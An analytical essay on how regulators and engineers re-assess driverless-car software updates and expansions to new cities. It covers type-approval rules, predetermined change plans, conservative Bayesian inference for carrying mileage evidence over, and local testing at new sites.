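UN Regulation 156, from 2021, covers software updates to vehicles in general. The manufacturer must run an audited system for managing updates, and must assess and record whether each update affects any approved system. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides whether the existing approval still holds or further assessment or tests are needed. The software in an approved system has an identification number, which the manufacturer must change when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised version of the regulation makes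 these numbers mandatory for updates to cars already registered.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), rely on Regulation 156 for updates. They treat two vehicles as the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects, which are the vehicle features that significantly influence the driving system's performance and the system's "characteristics and design". That definition has no numerical threshold, so someone must judge whether a retrained detector makes a new type. When a manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish the software in older cars from that in new ones, for example after a hardware change, the regulation says that the manufacturer and the authority should avoid duplicating tests where possible.

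EU approval alone is not enough to run driverless taxis in a city. Member states can still regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, and the driving system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. A site can also change after approval. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. A garage owner who adds a ramp would presumably have to follow that process. The same amendment prepares for unlimited sales of cars with this feature. Until then, EU law had capped registrations of each fully automated type at 1,500 a year.

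UN Regulation No. 185, the UN regulation written specifically for automated driving, was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved it in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The objection period the United Nations announced runs until the end of January 2027. Unless objections block it, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, except in countries that have rejected it or opted not to apply it yet.

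According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The effect of a change therefore depends largely on whether the safety case still holds, which is hard to put into words. Draft guidance on this part of the regulation used the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows". In April 2026 WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed adding traffic density and types of moving object (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). These additions matter because people in a second city might drive exactly as they do in the first, but among trams and three times as many bicycles.

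### California's two approvals

In California, a company may need two approvals to expand its ODD. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions a company may deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service.

On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger ODD for Waymo. The approval added parts of northern and southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and allowed the company to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which it did on 28 January in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The commission requires this step when a change in operations would "materially affect" the approaches in the plan, which covers areas such as helping riders and responding to emergencies. Anyone could protest within 20 days, and the update would take effect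 only once the commission's staff approved it in writing. In the previous round, the commission's approval came about six weeks after the DMV's.

The two reviews cover different problems, so the second does not just repeat the first. A car may drive well in Sacramento even if the company has no good way to help a passenger stranded there.

However, checking only for changes to the ODD can miss other changes that matter. Apart from the map, Waymo's description of its ODD did not change from the one the DMV approved in March 2025. It includes all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The same description applies to the Ojai and the older Jaguar, so it does not reflect the change of vehicle, and the DMV had to approve the Ojai separately.

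The approved map also covers many towns, and Waymo can adjust its actual service area within it, so the company decides when each town is ready. Waymo wrote that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments". It also wrote that it completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area and updates the software for local driving conditions.

### Medical software, other AI products and weapons

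American medical law has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. Normally a manufacturer needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. A company that often retrains its software could therefore need many submissions. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan contains a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

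A company whose software finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanner models, and to release each version only if it finds at least 92% of nodules on every scanner model. The company can release a version that passes without another submission, but not one that finds only 90%, or one that also looks for broken ribs, because the plan does not cover that use.

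The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar exemption. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, or one that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. Under the Act as adopted, these obligations start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act largely leaves cars to type-approval law.

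US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, has a stricter trigger. Under its January 2023 version, changes to a system after its initial operational testing lead to further testing, including regression tests to check that critical safety features have not degraded. A modified version of an autonomous weapon that requires senior officials' approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments differ substantially from those approved before. Unlike most of the vehicle rules, the directive thus treats new software and new operating environments alike.

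### Approval for every significant change

Under this design, someone with no stake in the release examines it before it reaches the public. That matters most for rare, severe failures that take hundreds of millions of miles to show up in a fleet's record. To get approval, the company also has to write down why it thinks the change is safe, and people sometimes find mistakes that way.

Type approval has serious practical weaknesses. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that it requires lawmakers to write rules before a technology can enter the market, and authorities to acquire enough expertise to write them well. They add that this can put a market at a disadvantage against countries that let manufacturers certify themselves.

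The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless vehicles in the United States, argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft global rules call for. It also objects that the rules include no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal, and says that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvement. The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its point about capacity is plausible, because an authority with a few specialists could not examine a new driving model from every company every month.

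Bloomfield and colleagues warned that holding an update back can also be dangerous. If a fix takes three months to approve, vehicles stay on the road with a known fault in the meantime. To work, this design needs a fast route for urgent fixes, though companies would then want to describe many updates as urgent.

The rule also gives companies a reason to call changes minor, because a significant change might wait three months for approval while a minor one could be released the next day. This puts pressure on engineers who classify borderline changes. A company can also divide a large change into several small ones. Words such as "essential", "materially" and "substantial" are vague enough to allow both practices, and the company usually makes the first classification because only it knows the system well enough. To discourage misclassification, the authority could use the records that Regulation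 156 requires to inspect a random sample of the changes a company called minor, and penalize bad classifications.

### Approval in advance of a range of changes

A predetermined plan weakens that incentive, because the company no longer needs to call a change minor to release it quickly. The authority reviews the plan once, when nobody is waiting for a particular update, and can set the pass mark before anyone knows the results. The company gets a predictable schedule. For a pedestrian detector, the plan might allow monthly retraining on pictures from approved cities, provided that the new version misses no more people than the old one in any of 20 groups, such as children, wheelchair users and people in the rain.

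Such plans work only for changes that people can foresee and measure. The lung software has one task with a fairly clear right answer, while a driverless car encounters thousands of situations, often with no single correct action. A plan could cover the detector reasonably well, but would be much harder to write for a new planner or an end-to-end model.

A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an inadequate retrained detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such versions and tests each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data, and the company should have to report the failures as well as the pass.

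A looser form of advance approval covers the company's procedures instead of a list of changes. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that carmakers have an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would then not need new approval for model updates. This would save work, but an authority can approve a sensible procedure that still produces a bad model. The Alliance similarly objects to regulating safety management because rules about process depend on the judgement of the people involved and do not set a minimum level of safety. That objection seems sound, and it applies equally to processes that let manufacturers skip an approval. A procedure would be easier to trust if the authority also tested some of the resulting model versions itself.

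### Self-certification with later enforcement

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a car or an update before release, but it can investigate defects and order a recall. States may also require permits, as California does, so a driverless taxi may still need approval to carry the public. Developers of language models also mostly set their own rules for when to re-evaluate a model.

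The same UN talks produced a global technical regulation for countries that, like the United States, do not use UN type approval. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the draft regulation's requirements included a safety case and monitoring after release. Each country can put all, some or none of the regulation into national law. The Alliance supported the regulation, but opposed review before deployment and asked for rules on ODD changes that do "not require full recertification for incremental adjustments". GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, whose topics may include safety cases and testing.

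Self-certification allows a company to release a fix the same day. It also keeps the manufacturer clearly responsible, since no official approved the update, and lets the regulator concentrate on cars that are causing problems. The Alliance adds that American traffic laws differ from town to town and change often, so regulating a separate software version for each place would be impractical. Requiring approval whenever a town moved a bus lane would be unreasonable.

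The case against self-certification is that enforcement starts late. A regulator can act quickly when cars stop in front of fire engines every week, because people notice. It has much less evidence if an update makes fatal crashes five times as common, because even with a fleet as large as Waymo's, distinguishing the rise from chance might take years. More common types of crash may give an earlier warning, but only if the fault causes those too. Self-certification therefore seems best suited to changes whose failures would be frequent, visible and mild.

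No single design suits every change. It would make sense to require approval for a new kind of driving system or a substantially different ODD, to use a predetermined plan for routine retraining, and to leave changes to the passenger app to the company. Somebody would still have to decide which group a change belongs to, and the company would still have an incentive to choose the one with the lightest requirements.

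### Small changes that nobody assesses together

Suppose a company may release any update that raises the crash rate by up to 2%, because it considers that too small to matter. If 50 updates in a row each raise the rate by 2%, it becomes 1.02^50, or almost 2.7, times what it was. This is a worst case, since real updates are usually meant to make the car safer, and most probably do. But people might not notice the increase while it was happening, because the effect of one such update would be far smaller than the margin of error on even Waymo's injury rate.

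A comparison with human drivers would not reveal the problem soon either. The EU's regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers could double its injury crash rate and still have 64% fewer, so its risk would be well below the level the regulation calls unreasonable. To detect deterioration, an authority has to compare the new version with an old version of the same system as well as with human drivers.

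If engineers compare each release only with the one before, a slow decline passes every time. Comparing it with the last version that had a full assessment shows the accumulated difference, which in the example exceeds 10% at the fifth update. FDA guidance on device changes similarly uses the most recently cleared device as the baseline.

Under a 2013 EU regulation on assessing risk, a company that proposes a safety-related change to the railway system must judge whether the change is significant, using criteria such as how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could reverse it. One criterion, "additionality", requires the company to also consider all recent safety-related changes that it judged not significant. A signalling supplier that has recently made nine such changes must therefore consider all ten together when it proposes another.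 Vehicle authorities could apply the same rule to driverless cars, using the update records that manufacturers already have to keep under Regulation 156.

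## Working out how much of the earlier evidence still counts

Suppose a company's cars have driven 69 million miles in Phoenix without killing anyone. The company now wants to operate in Denver, or to replace version 7 of its software with version 8. The Phoenix record is some evidence about how safe the cars will be after either change, but assessors need a way to decide how much of it to count.

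### Keeping everything or discarding everything

The simplest policy is to add the new miles to the old ones as if nothing had changed. Suppose version 7 drives 275 million miles without a death, which meets the 95% standard in the RAND calculation, and version 8 then drives 5 million miles, also without a death. The combined record of 280 million miles still meets the standard. But even if version 8 were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would have a 58% chance of driving 5 million miles without a death, so the combined record could meet the standard despite the danger.

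Some analysts instead extrapolate a trend, often in disengagements, which are the occasions in road tests when a human driver takes over from the software. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's data. They recommend the method for planning tests but not for judging safety. A falling trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the forecast has to hold for the latest version. If that version is much worse than earlier ones, the forecast won't change until the new version starts to fail.

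The opposite policy is to discard the old record after any change. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, comes close to this. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the standard accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They think it is reasonable to call this too strict, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do.

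For a driverless fleet, the strict policy would make the 95% standard almost unreachable. At Waymo's recent pace of roughly 50 million miles every three months, a version would have to stay in service unchanged for more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles. A company that released monthly updates would never reach that total. The policy also discourages repairs, since a company with 270 million clean miles would lose credit for all of them if it fixed a dangerous fault.

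### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor count part of the earlier evidence. It is easiest to explain by starting with one version of a car in one city.

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity, here the car's death rate per mile. After the road test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a car with that death rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the new probabilities, called the posterior.

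A full prior needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can defend that many numbers. They matter a great deal when the record contains no deaths, because the data then do little to correct them. CBI asks only for the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues use two:

- The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its developers' goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate.
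- The car's death rate cannot be lower than one per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. CBI uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim being tested. Here the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The worst-case prior gives a probability of 90% to a car exactly at the goal and 10% to a car very slightly above the human rate. A car better than the goal would be more likely to have a clean record, so allowing for one would raise the assessor's confidence. Among cars worse than the human rate, one just above it has the best chance of passing undetected, because one far above it would probably kill someone during the test.

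After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence in the goal, ε is the goal and p is the human rate. Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

When θ is 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is 69 million miles. When θ is 0.1, the logarithm is 5.14 and n is 476 million miles. The RAND figure of 275 million miles, calculated without a prior belief, lies between them.

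A strong prior belief therefore saves about 400 million miles of driving, so an assessor who claims a prior belief of 90% should have good reasons for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the verification of simple safety subsystems and on how often similar systems verified in a similar way turned out to be free of safety faults. The method cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor has stated no belief that would justify one.

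The worst-case prior is a two-point prior, the least favourable one consistent with the assessor's beliefs, so any fuller prior that agrees with those beliefs gives at least as much confidence. It doesn't represent what the assessor believes, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Nobody thinks that a car must be either exactly at the goal or just over the limit. The guarantee holds only for a particular claim, set of data and statistical model, and a different claim needs a different worst case.

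Finding the worst case takes mathematics, because people's intuitions about what is cautious can be wrong. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this with a surprising example in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose an old program is equally likely to be one that fails once in 1,000 runs or one that fails once in 100,000, and its replacement is certainly no worse. Using the same odds for the replacement seems cautious. An assessor who does so will expect 1.7 failures per 100,000 runs after seeing 5,000 runs without a failure.

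But in the bad case, the replacement might be better than the old program and fail only once in 5,000 runs. The assessor should then expect 6.3 failures per 100,000 runs. A program that fails once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly have failed during the test, while one that fails once in 5,000 has a 37% chance of passing. Assuming that the replacement might be as bad as the old program therefore makes the test look more informative than it is.

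### Moving the evidence to a new city or version

To use evidence from Phoenix in Denver, the assessor needs a third belief, held with some confidence φ, that the car's death rate is no higher in Denver than in Phoenix. The same mathematics applies when the software changes from version 7 to version 8 in one city. Zhao and colleagues keep the 90% belief about the old situation and assume almost nothing about the new one beyond this third belief.

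The worst case now contains three possibilities. With φ at 80%, their probabilities change like this:

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles in Phoenix | After another 177 million in Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car meets the goal in both cities | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| It is slightly worse than human drivers in both | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| It is nearly perfect in Phoenix but slightly worse than human drivers in Denver | 20% | 21% | 4% |

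The Phoenix miles are evidence against only the second possibility. A car that is nearly perfect in Phoenix would have a clean record there no matter how it drives in Denver, so only miles in Denver can make the third possibility less likely.

With n₁ clean miles in Phoenix and n₂ in Denver, the lowest confidence that the car is no deadlier in Denver than human drivers is G / (G + B + S), where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n₁ + n₂)

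B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n₁ + n₂)

S = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n₂

These are the weights of the three possibilities in the table, in order. The last one leaves out the tiny chance that a nearly perfect car kills someone in Phoenix. Solving for 95% confidence gives the miles needed in Denver:

| Confidence that Denver is no worse | After 69 million clean miles in Phoenix | With no Phoenix record |
|---|---|---|
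| 100% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 97% | 49 million | 97 million |
| 95% | 72 million | 112 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the 100%, 99% and 80% cases after driving in Phoenix, and put the 80% case at about 170 million miles. The other figures follow from their formula. One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement, and at 80% confidence the company needs far more than the 69 million miles that were enough in Phoenix.

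The Phoenix record is still worth using, even though assessing Denver afresh appears to need only 69 million miles. That figure assumes 90% confidence that the car meets the goal in Denver, whereas in the two-city calculation the assessor has that confidence only about Phoenix. Subtracting the 20% doubt about the move leaves 70% in the worst case, and with that prior, Denver alone would take 194 million miles. The Phoenix record reduces this to 177 million, so it helps, but much less than a strong belief about Denver would. Using the Phoenix record and starting afresh with 90% confidence in Denver require the same mileage when the assessor is about 95% confident that Denver is no worse than Phoenix.

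One sentence in the paper says the 80% case shows that the car is "100 times safer than humans". This is a slip, because the calculation uses the human rate as its limit. The hundredfold improvement is the developers' goal, and the assessor has some confidence before the test that the car meets it.

More driving in Phoenix reduces the miles required in Denver only up to a point. At 80% confidence, the Denver requirement falls to a minimum of about 161 million miles after some 360 million clean miles in Phoenix, then rises. A nearly perfect car is more likely to produce an extremely long clean record than a car that merely meets the goal, and in the worst case the nearly perfect car is the one that does badly in Denver. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

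Hardly anyone would treat superb driving in Phoenix as a reason to expect worse driving in Denver. The result arises because the stated beliefs omit an assumption most people would make, that a car which does extremely well in one city is unlikely to do badly in the next. Salako and colleagues consider it an advantage of CBI that strange worst cases prompt assessors to look for such omissions.

They also consider an assessor who has separate grounds for 90% confidence that the car meets the goal in the new city. They round the human rate to one death per 100 million miles, so a fresh start takes 75.5 million miles. If the car has already driven that far in the old city, and the assessor is 95% confident that the new city is no worse, their formula requires about 51 million miles there. At 80% confidence it requires about 88 million, which is more than a fresh start. Carrying evidence over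 therefore saves driving only when the assessor strongly believes that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

### A change of season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that stays in the same city, with the same software, as the seasons change from autumn and winter to spring and summer. They count scenarios (short episodes of driving) instead of miles. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 in spring and summer. For each half of the year, the assessor has a prior confidence of 80% that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor also has a prior confidence of 90% that the failure rate is no higher in spring and summer than in autumn and winter.

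In the paper's example, the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace an estimated 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The confidence figures seem too high to be guaranteed minimums. A prior that gives 80% to a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% to a rate just above one in 1,000 is compatible with all the stated beliefs. After 200 clean scenarios and no winter evidence, it gives only 82.7% confidence, so the guaranteed minimum can't be higher than that. The paper omits its proof, which makes the difference hard to trace. The formula from Salako and colleagues gives at most 84.7% confidence after the 1,000 winter scenarios,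 which makes them equivalent to roughly 160 summer ones. Counting six or eight old scenarios as one new one therefore looks about right for this example, but the ratio would be different with other beliefs or amounts of driving.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Zhao and colleagues' formula covers a new version mathematically, but an assessor still has to justify believing that the new version is no worse than the old one.

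### Where the "no worse than before" figure comes from

Regulators already accept arguments of this kind without numbers. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case where anyone had expressed belief in such a claim as a probability. This gap is serious because the difference between 97% and 99% makes a difference of 30 million miles in the Denver example.

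They suggest several ways to choose this number. Programmers who try to fix a bug succeed more often than they make matters worse, so an assessor could cautiously use 50%. In the example above, however, using 50% would mean driving about 303 million new miles, more than the RAND calculation requires with no prior belief.

The case for counting earlier evidence is stronger when the only change is an added safety monitor. If the monitor catches some of the old failures and causes no new ones, the new version must be at least as safe. But a monitor that brakes for no reason could cause a rear-end collision, so this argument doesn't justify certainty either.

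Salako and colleagues recommend looking at how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. Suppose a company has made 100 comparable updates and none did harm. If 3% of updates did harm, a run of 100 harmless ones would still occur about one time in 20, so the record supports putting the share of harmless updates nearer 97% than 99%. The company would also have to know that all 100 were harmless. It can't know this directly for fatal crashes, because no version drove far enough. It could use injury crashes or simulated crashes instead, but then it must assume that an update that reduces those also reduces deaths.

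For a new site, an assessor can compare how often each kind of situation occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that their 90% figure is "motivated by" the seasonal drop in adverse situations from 14% to 9%, but they don't derive it. Such a drop would support the belief if the car's failure rate within each kind of situation stayed the same. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of situation, of how often each occurs multiplied by how often the car fails in it, so if only the frequencies change and hard situations become rarer, the overall rate must fall.

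The failure rate within each kind of situation may change too. In the earlier example, the car failed only in adverse situations, which are rarer in summer, so its failures fell from 14 per 100,000 situations in winter to 9 in summer. But suppose more children play in the street in good weather, and the car now fails in one "easy" situation in 10,000. This adds 9.1 failures per 100,000 situations and brings the total to about 18, which makes summer more dangerous than winter. Littlewood and colleagues note that the Ariane 5 project made a similar mistake when it assumed that the new rocket would be no harder on the inertial unit than the old one.

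The frequencies are uncertain as well. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a set of test scenarios with the conditions in a car's target operational domain when the assessor has only a limited sample of those conditions. The method combines the sample with a range of priors instead of one, so each estimate is an interval.

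For example, suppose an assessor sees 18 adverse situations among 200 in Denver. Earlier knowledge, weighted as another 50 observations, suggests a share of 5% to 20%. The combined estimate is then 8.2% to 11.2%. If 14% of the test scenarios are adverse, that share is 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher than the estimate. For more than two kinds of situation, one of their measures takes half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency, which equals the largest difference in probability for any group of conditions.

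They hope to use this measure to justify the "no worse" belief, but a distance alone can't do that. The distance from winter to summer is the same as from summer to winter, so it doesn't show which season is safer. Risk can also change a lot when the distance is small. If a car fails only on black ice, and black ice goes from 0.1% of situations to 1%, the distance could be less than one percentage point while the failure rate rises tenfold. To support the belief, an assessor needs to know which conditions are hard for this particular car, and to have checked that they are still the hard ones at the new site.

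### Whether evidence can carry over between learned versions

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that data from earlier versions of a learned component can support any reliability claim about a new one. They argue that people can't explain how such a model works, and so can't show that what was true of one version is still true of the next. They expect every new version to need some road testing of its own.

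Their objection is strong against arguments that depend on tracing what the change affects, since nobody can do this for a retrained network. However, an assessor could still base the belief on the results of past retrainings and on tests of both versions, neither of which requires explaining the network. A complete ban on carrying evidence over therefore seems too strict, though few developers could yet justify a figure as high as 99%.

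Deciding how much of the old evidence still counts is hardest for fatal crashes, because a company needs the old record most there and has the least evidence there that the new version is no worse. It can measure the new version's rate of injury crashes in a few million miles, so it has little need of the old record for those.

A conventional safety subsystem may allow some of the earlier evidence to still count after developers retrain the driving model. If the subsystem is simple and verified, prevents most accidents, and stays unchanged, the death rate may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, since a retrained model makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

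Different ways of stating a belief can also lead to very different mileages. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing whichever statement gives the most favourable result would be "an unethical and dangerous practice". Assessors can guard against this by writing down the belief and the reasons for it before they calculate the mileage.

### Records with missing details

All the examples so far assume a record without failures. If one person had died during the test in Phoenix, the formula for a single city would require about 1.56 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the RAND method would require about 435 million. CBI requires more miles because the stated beliefs allow the good car to be nearly perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone during a test, so a death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one.

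The details in the log start to matter after a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compare assessors whose logs include the type of each failure with assessors who know only that a failure occurred.

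If no failures occur, assessors need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence, whether or not they would know a failure's type. After one failure, however, an assessor who knows its type needs, in one case, about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who does not. This assumes the assessor has grounds for thinking that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions.

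If the assessor can set a lower limit only on the two types of error combined, no amount of further success is enough. The assessor's beliefs then allow for a good monitor that sometimes raises false alarms but never misses a danger. A single missed danger permanently rules out that monitor, and confidence in the claim falls to zero.

The less detailed log thus leads to higher confidence, even though both assessors use a worst-case method. To be safe, an assessor who doesn't know the failure types can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. Few engineers would share the very sceptical reading behind the infinite requirement, but they would need evidence about each type of failure to rule it out. A company that wants to reuse its record later should therefore log the type of each failure, along with the software version and the driving conditions.

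Real logs can contain wrong labels or leave failures uncounted, which are worse problems than a missing label. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that this reconstruction is correct, and they don't model either problem.

The formulas also treat each mile or decision as independent of the last. Real driving comes in long stretches of similar conditions, and even an unreliable car might get through a dry summer without a failure. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, confidence first rises with the length of the clean record but eventually falls towards zero, because easy conditions could also explain a very long run of successes. Their results apply only between major updates or changes of surroundings. An assessor reusing such a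 record in Denver would have to allow for doubt about both independence and the move.

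## Verifying the system at a new site

Any evidence that the Phoenix record can't supply for Denver has to be collected in Denver. Teams collect it in much the same order for a taxi fleet, a warehouse truck or a hospital program. The team describes the site, compares it with places where the system already runs and writes tests for the differences. The team then runs the system under supervision before letting it run alone.

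### Describing the site

The team needs to know which conditions occur at the site, how often, and at what times. For a city, some of this data already exists. Weather stations have decades of snowfall figures, the council has traffic counts, and police reports list crash locations. The company collects the rest by sending out cars with sensors. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes*, people will at first drive Waymo's cars manually in Munich while the company maps the streets, and rides should begin towards the end of 2027.

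The team can send the cars on random routes or on routes chosen to pass places such as schools, stadiums and building sites. Random routes show how often each condition occurs, but most of the driving is on ordinary streets. The chosen routes turn up more unusual conditions but make them look more common than they are. A team can use both if it keeps the records separate and calculates frequencies only from the random drives. Rare conditions take many drives to find either way. If something happens on one drive in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 random drives for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

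Averages can also mislead. Suppose heavy rain takes up 3% of the year in Tampa but 20% of summer afternoons, when many people want a taxi home. A description that gives only the 3% understates how often the cars will drive in heavy rain. If conditions during later test drives keep differing from the description by more than chance would explain, the team should redo the description before trusting any result that depends on it.

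Some conditions at a new site can't be surveyed until the right season arrives. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo prepared for Denver's winter with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Those runs provide evidence about snow, but not about how soon Denver ploughs its side streets or where meltwater refreezes overnight.

### Listing what is new

For each condition in the description, the team asks where the system has met it before and how often. The answers might look like this:

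| Condition | Nearest earlier experience | Left to test |
|---|---|---|
| Snow in Denver | Winter runs in other states | Local ploughing, refrozen meltwater |
| Summer storms in Tampa | Rain in Miami and Orlando | Which streets flood, and how fast |
| Trolley trains in San Diego's streets | Trams in San Francisco | Local signals and crossings |
| Unmarked junctions in Munich, where traffic from the right goes first | American four-way stops | Nearly everything about the rule |
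| Driving on the left in Tokyo | None in the United States | Turns, lane choice, where to look for traffic |

The last row helps explain why foreign cities take longer. Waymo brought cars to Tokyo in April 2025 and then began adapting its technology and operations, according to California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*.

Two familiar conditions can be new in combination. A car may have driven often over tram rails and often in snow, but never over snow-covered tram rails. The team has to decide which combinations are common or dangerous enough to list in their own rows.

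Local emergency practice is probably the easiest thing to leave out, because maps don't show it. Police in one city may close a road with flares, while in another an officer may stand in the lane and wave a torch. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes working with local first responders so that they learn how to interact with the company's cars. Developers also need to learn how the local fire department lays its hoses and whom it expects to move.

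A team can use the car's performance to find differences between sites instead of relying on a list. Waymo (2025) describes comparing its driving in each new city with a proven baseline to identify local characteristics, then refining the system where necessary. This can find differences that nobody thought of, but only if they come up during the test period and affect something the company measures. A car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did in Austin, may score well on comfort and progress while breaking the law.

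### Writing local tests

Each row of the list needs tests. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger describe in unusual detail how engineers at a small company write them. The paper follows ten months of trials of the Kelo AD, a wheeled, hospital-style robot that disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. The light is harmful to people, so the robot switches off its lamps when its cameras detect anyone nearby.

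The developers used two kinds of test in real buildings. Two or three times a week, they held exploratory sessions without a formal plan, in which one developer tried to break the robot and the team fixed bugs on the spot. Once a feature was fairly stable, they ran endurance tests full-time for a week, following written procedures. They turned odd situations from the exploratory sessions into test cases for the endurance tests.

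The written tests added one difficulty at a time. The robot first had to detect a person while it was standing still, then a person partly hidden by a desk or a wall, then a person while the robot was moving. The whole disinfection run came only after these tests. This order makes it easier to trace a failure to whatever the latest test added.

Record-keeping was the weak point. The company had built a tool to link requirements, known hazards, bugs and test runs, but its engineers used it only occasionally because entering each run by hand took too long. Ortega and colleagues had 46 test reports to study but a list of 1,656 log files. This matters for re-verification because an engineer who wants to reuse a result at the next site has to know which version of the robot passed, and where.

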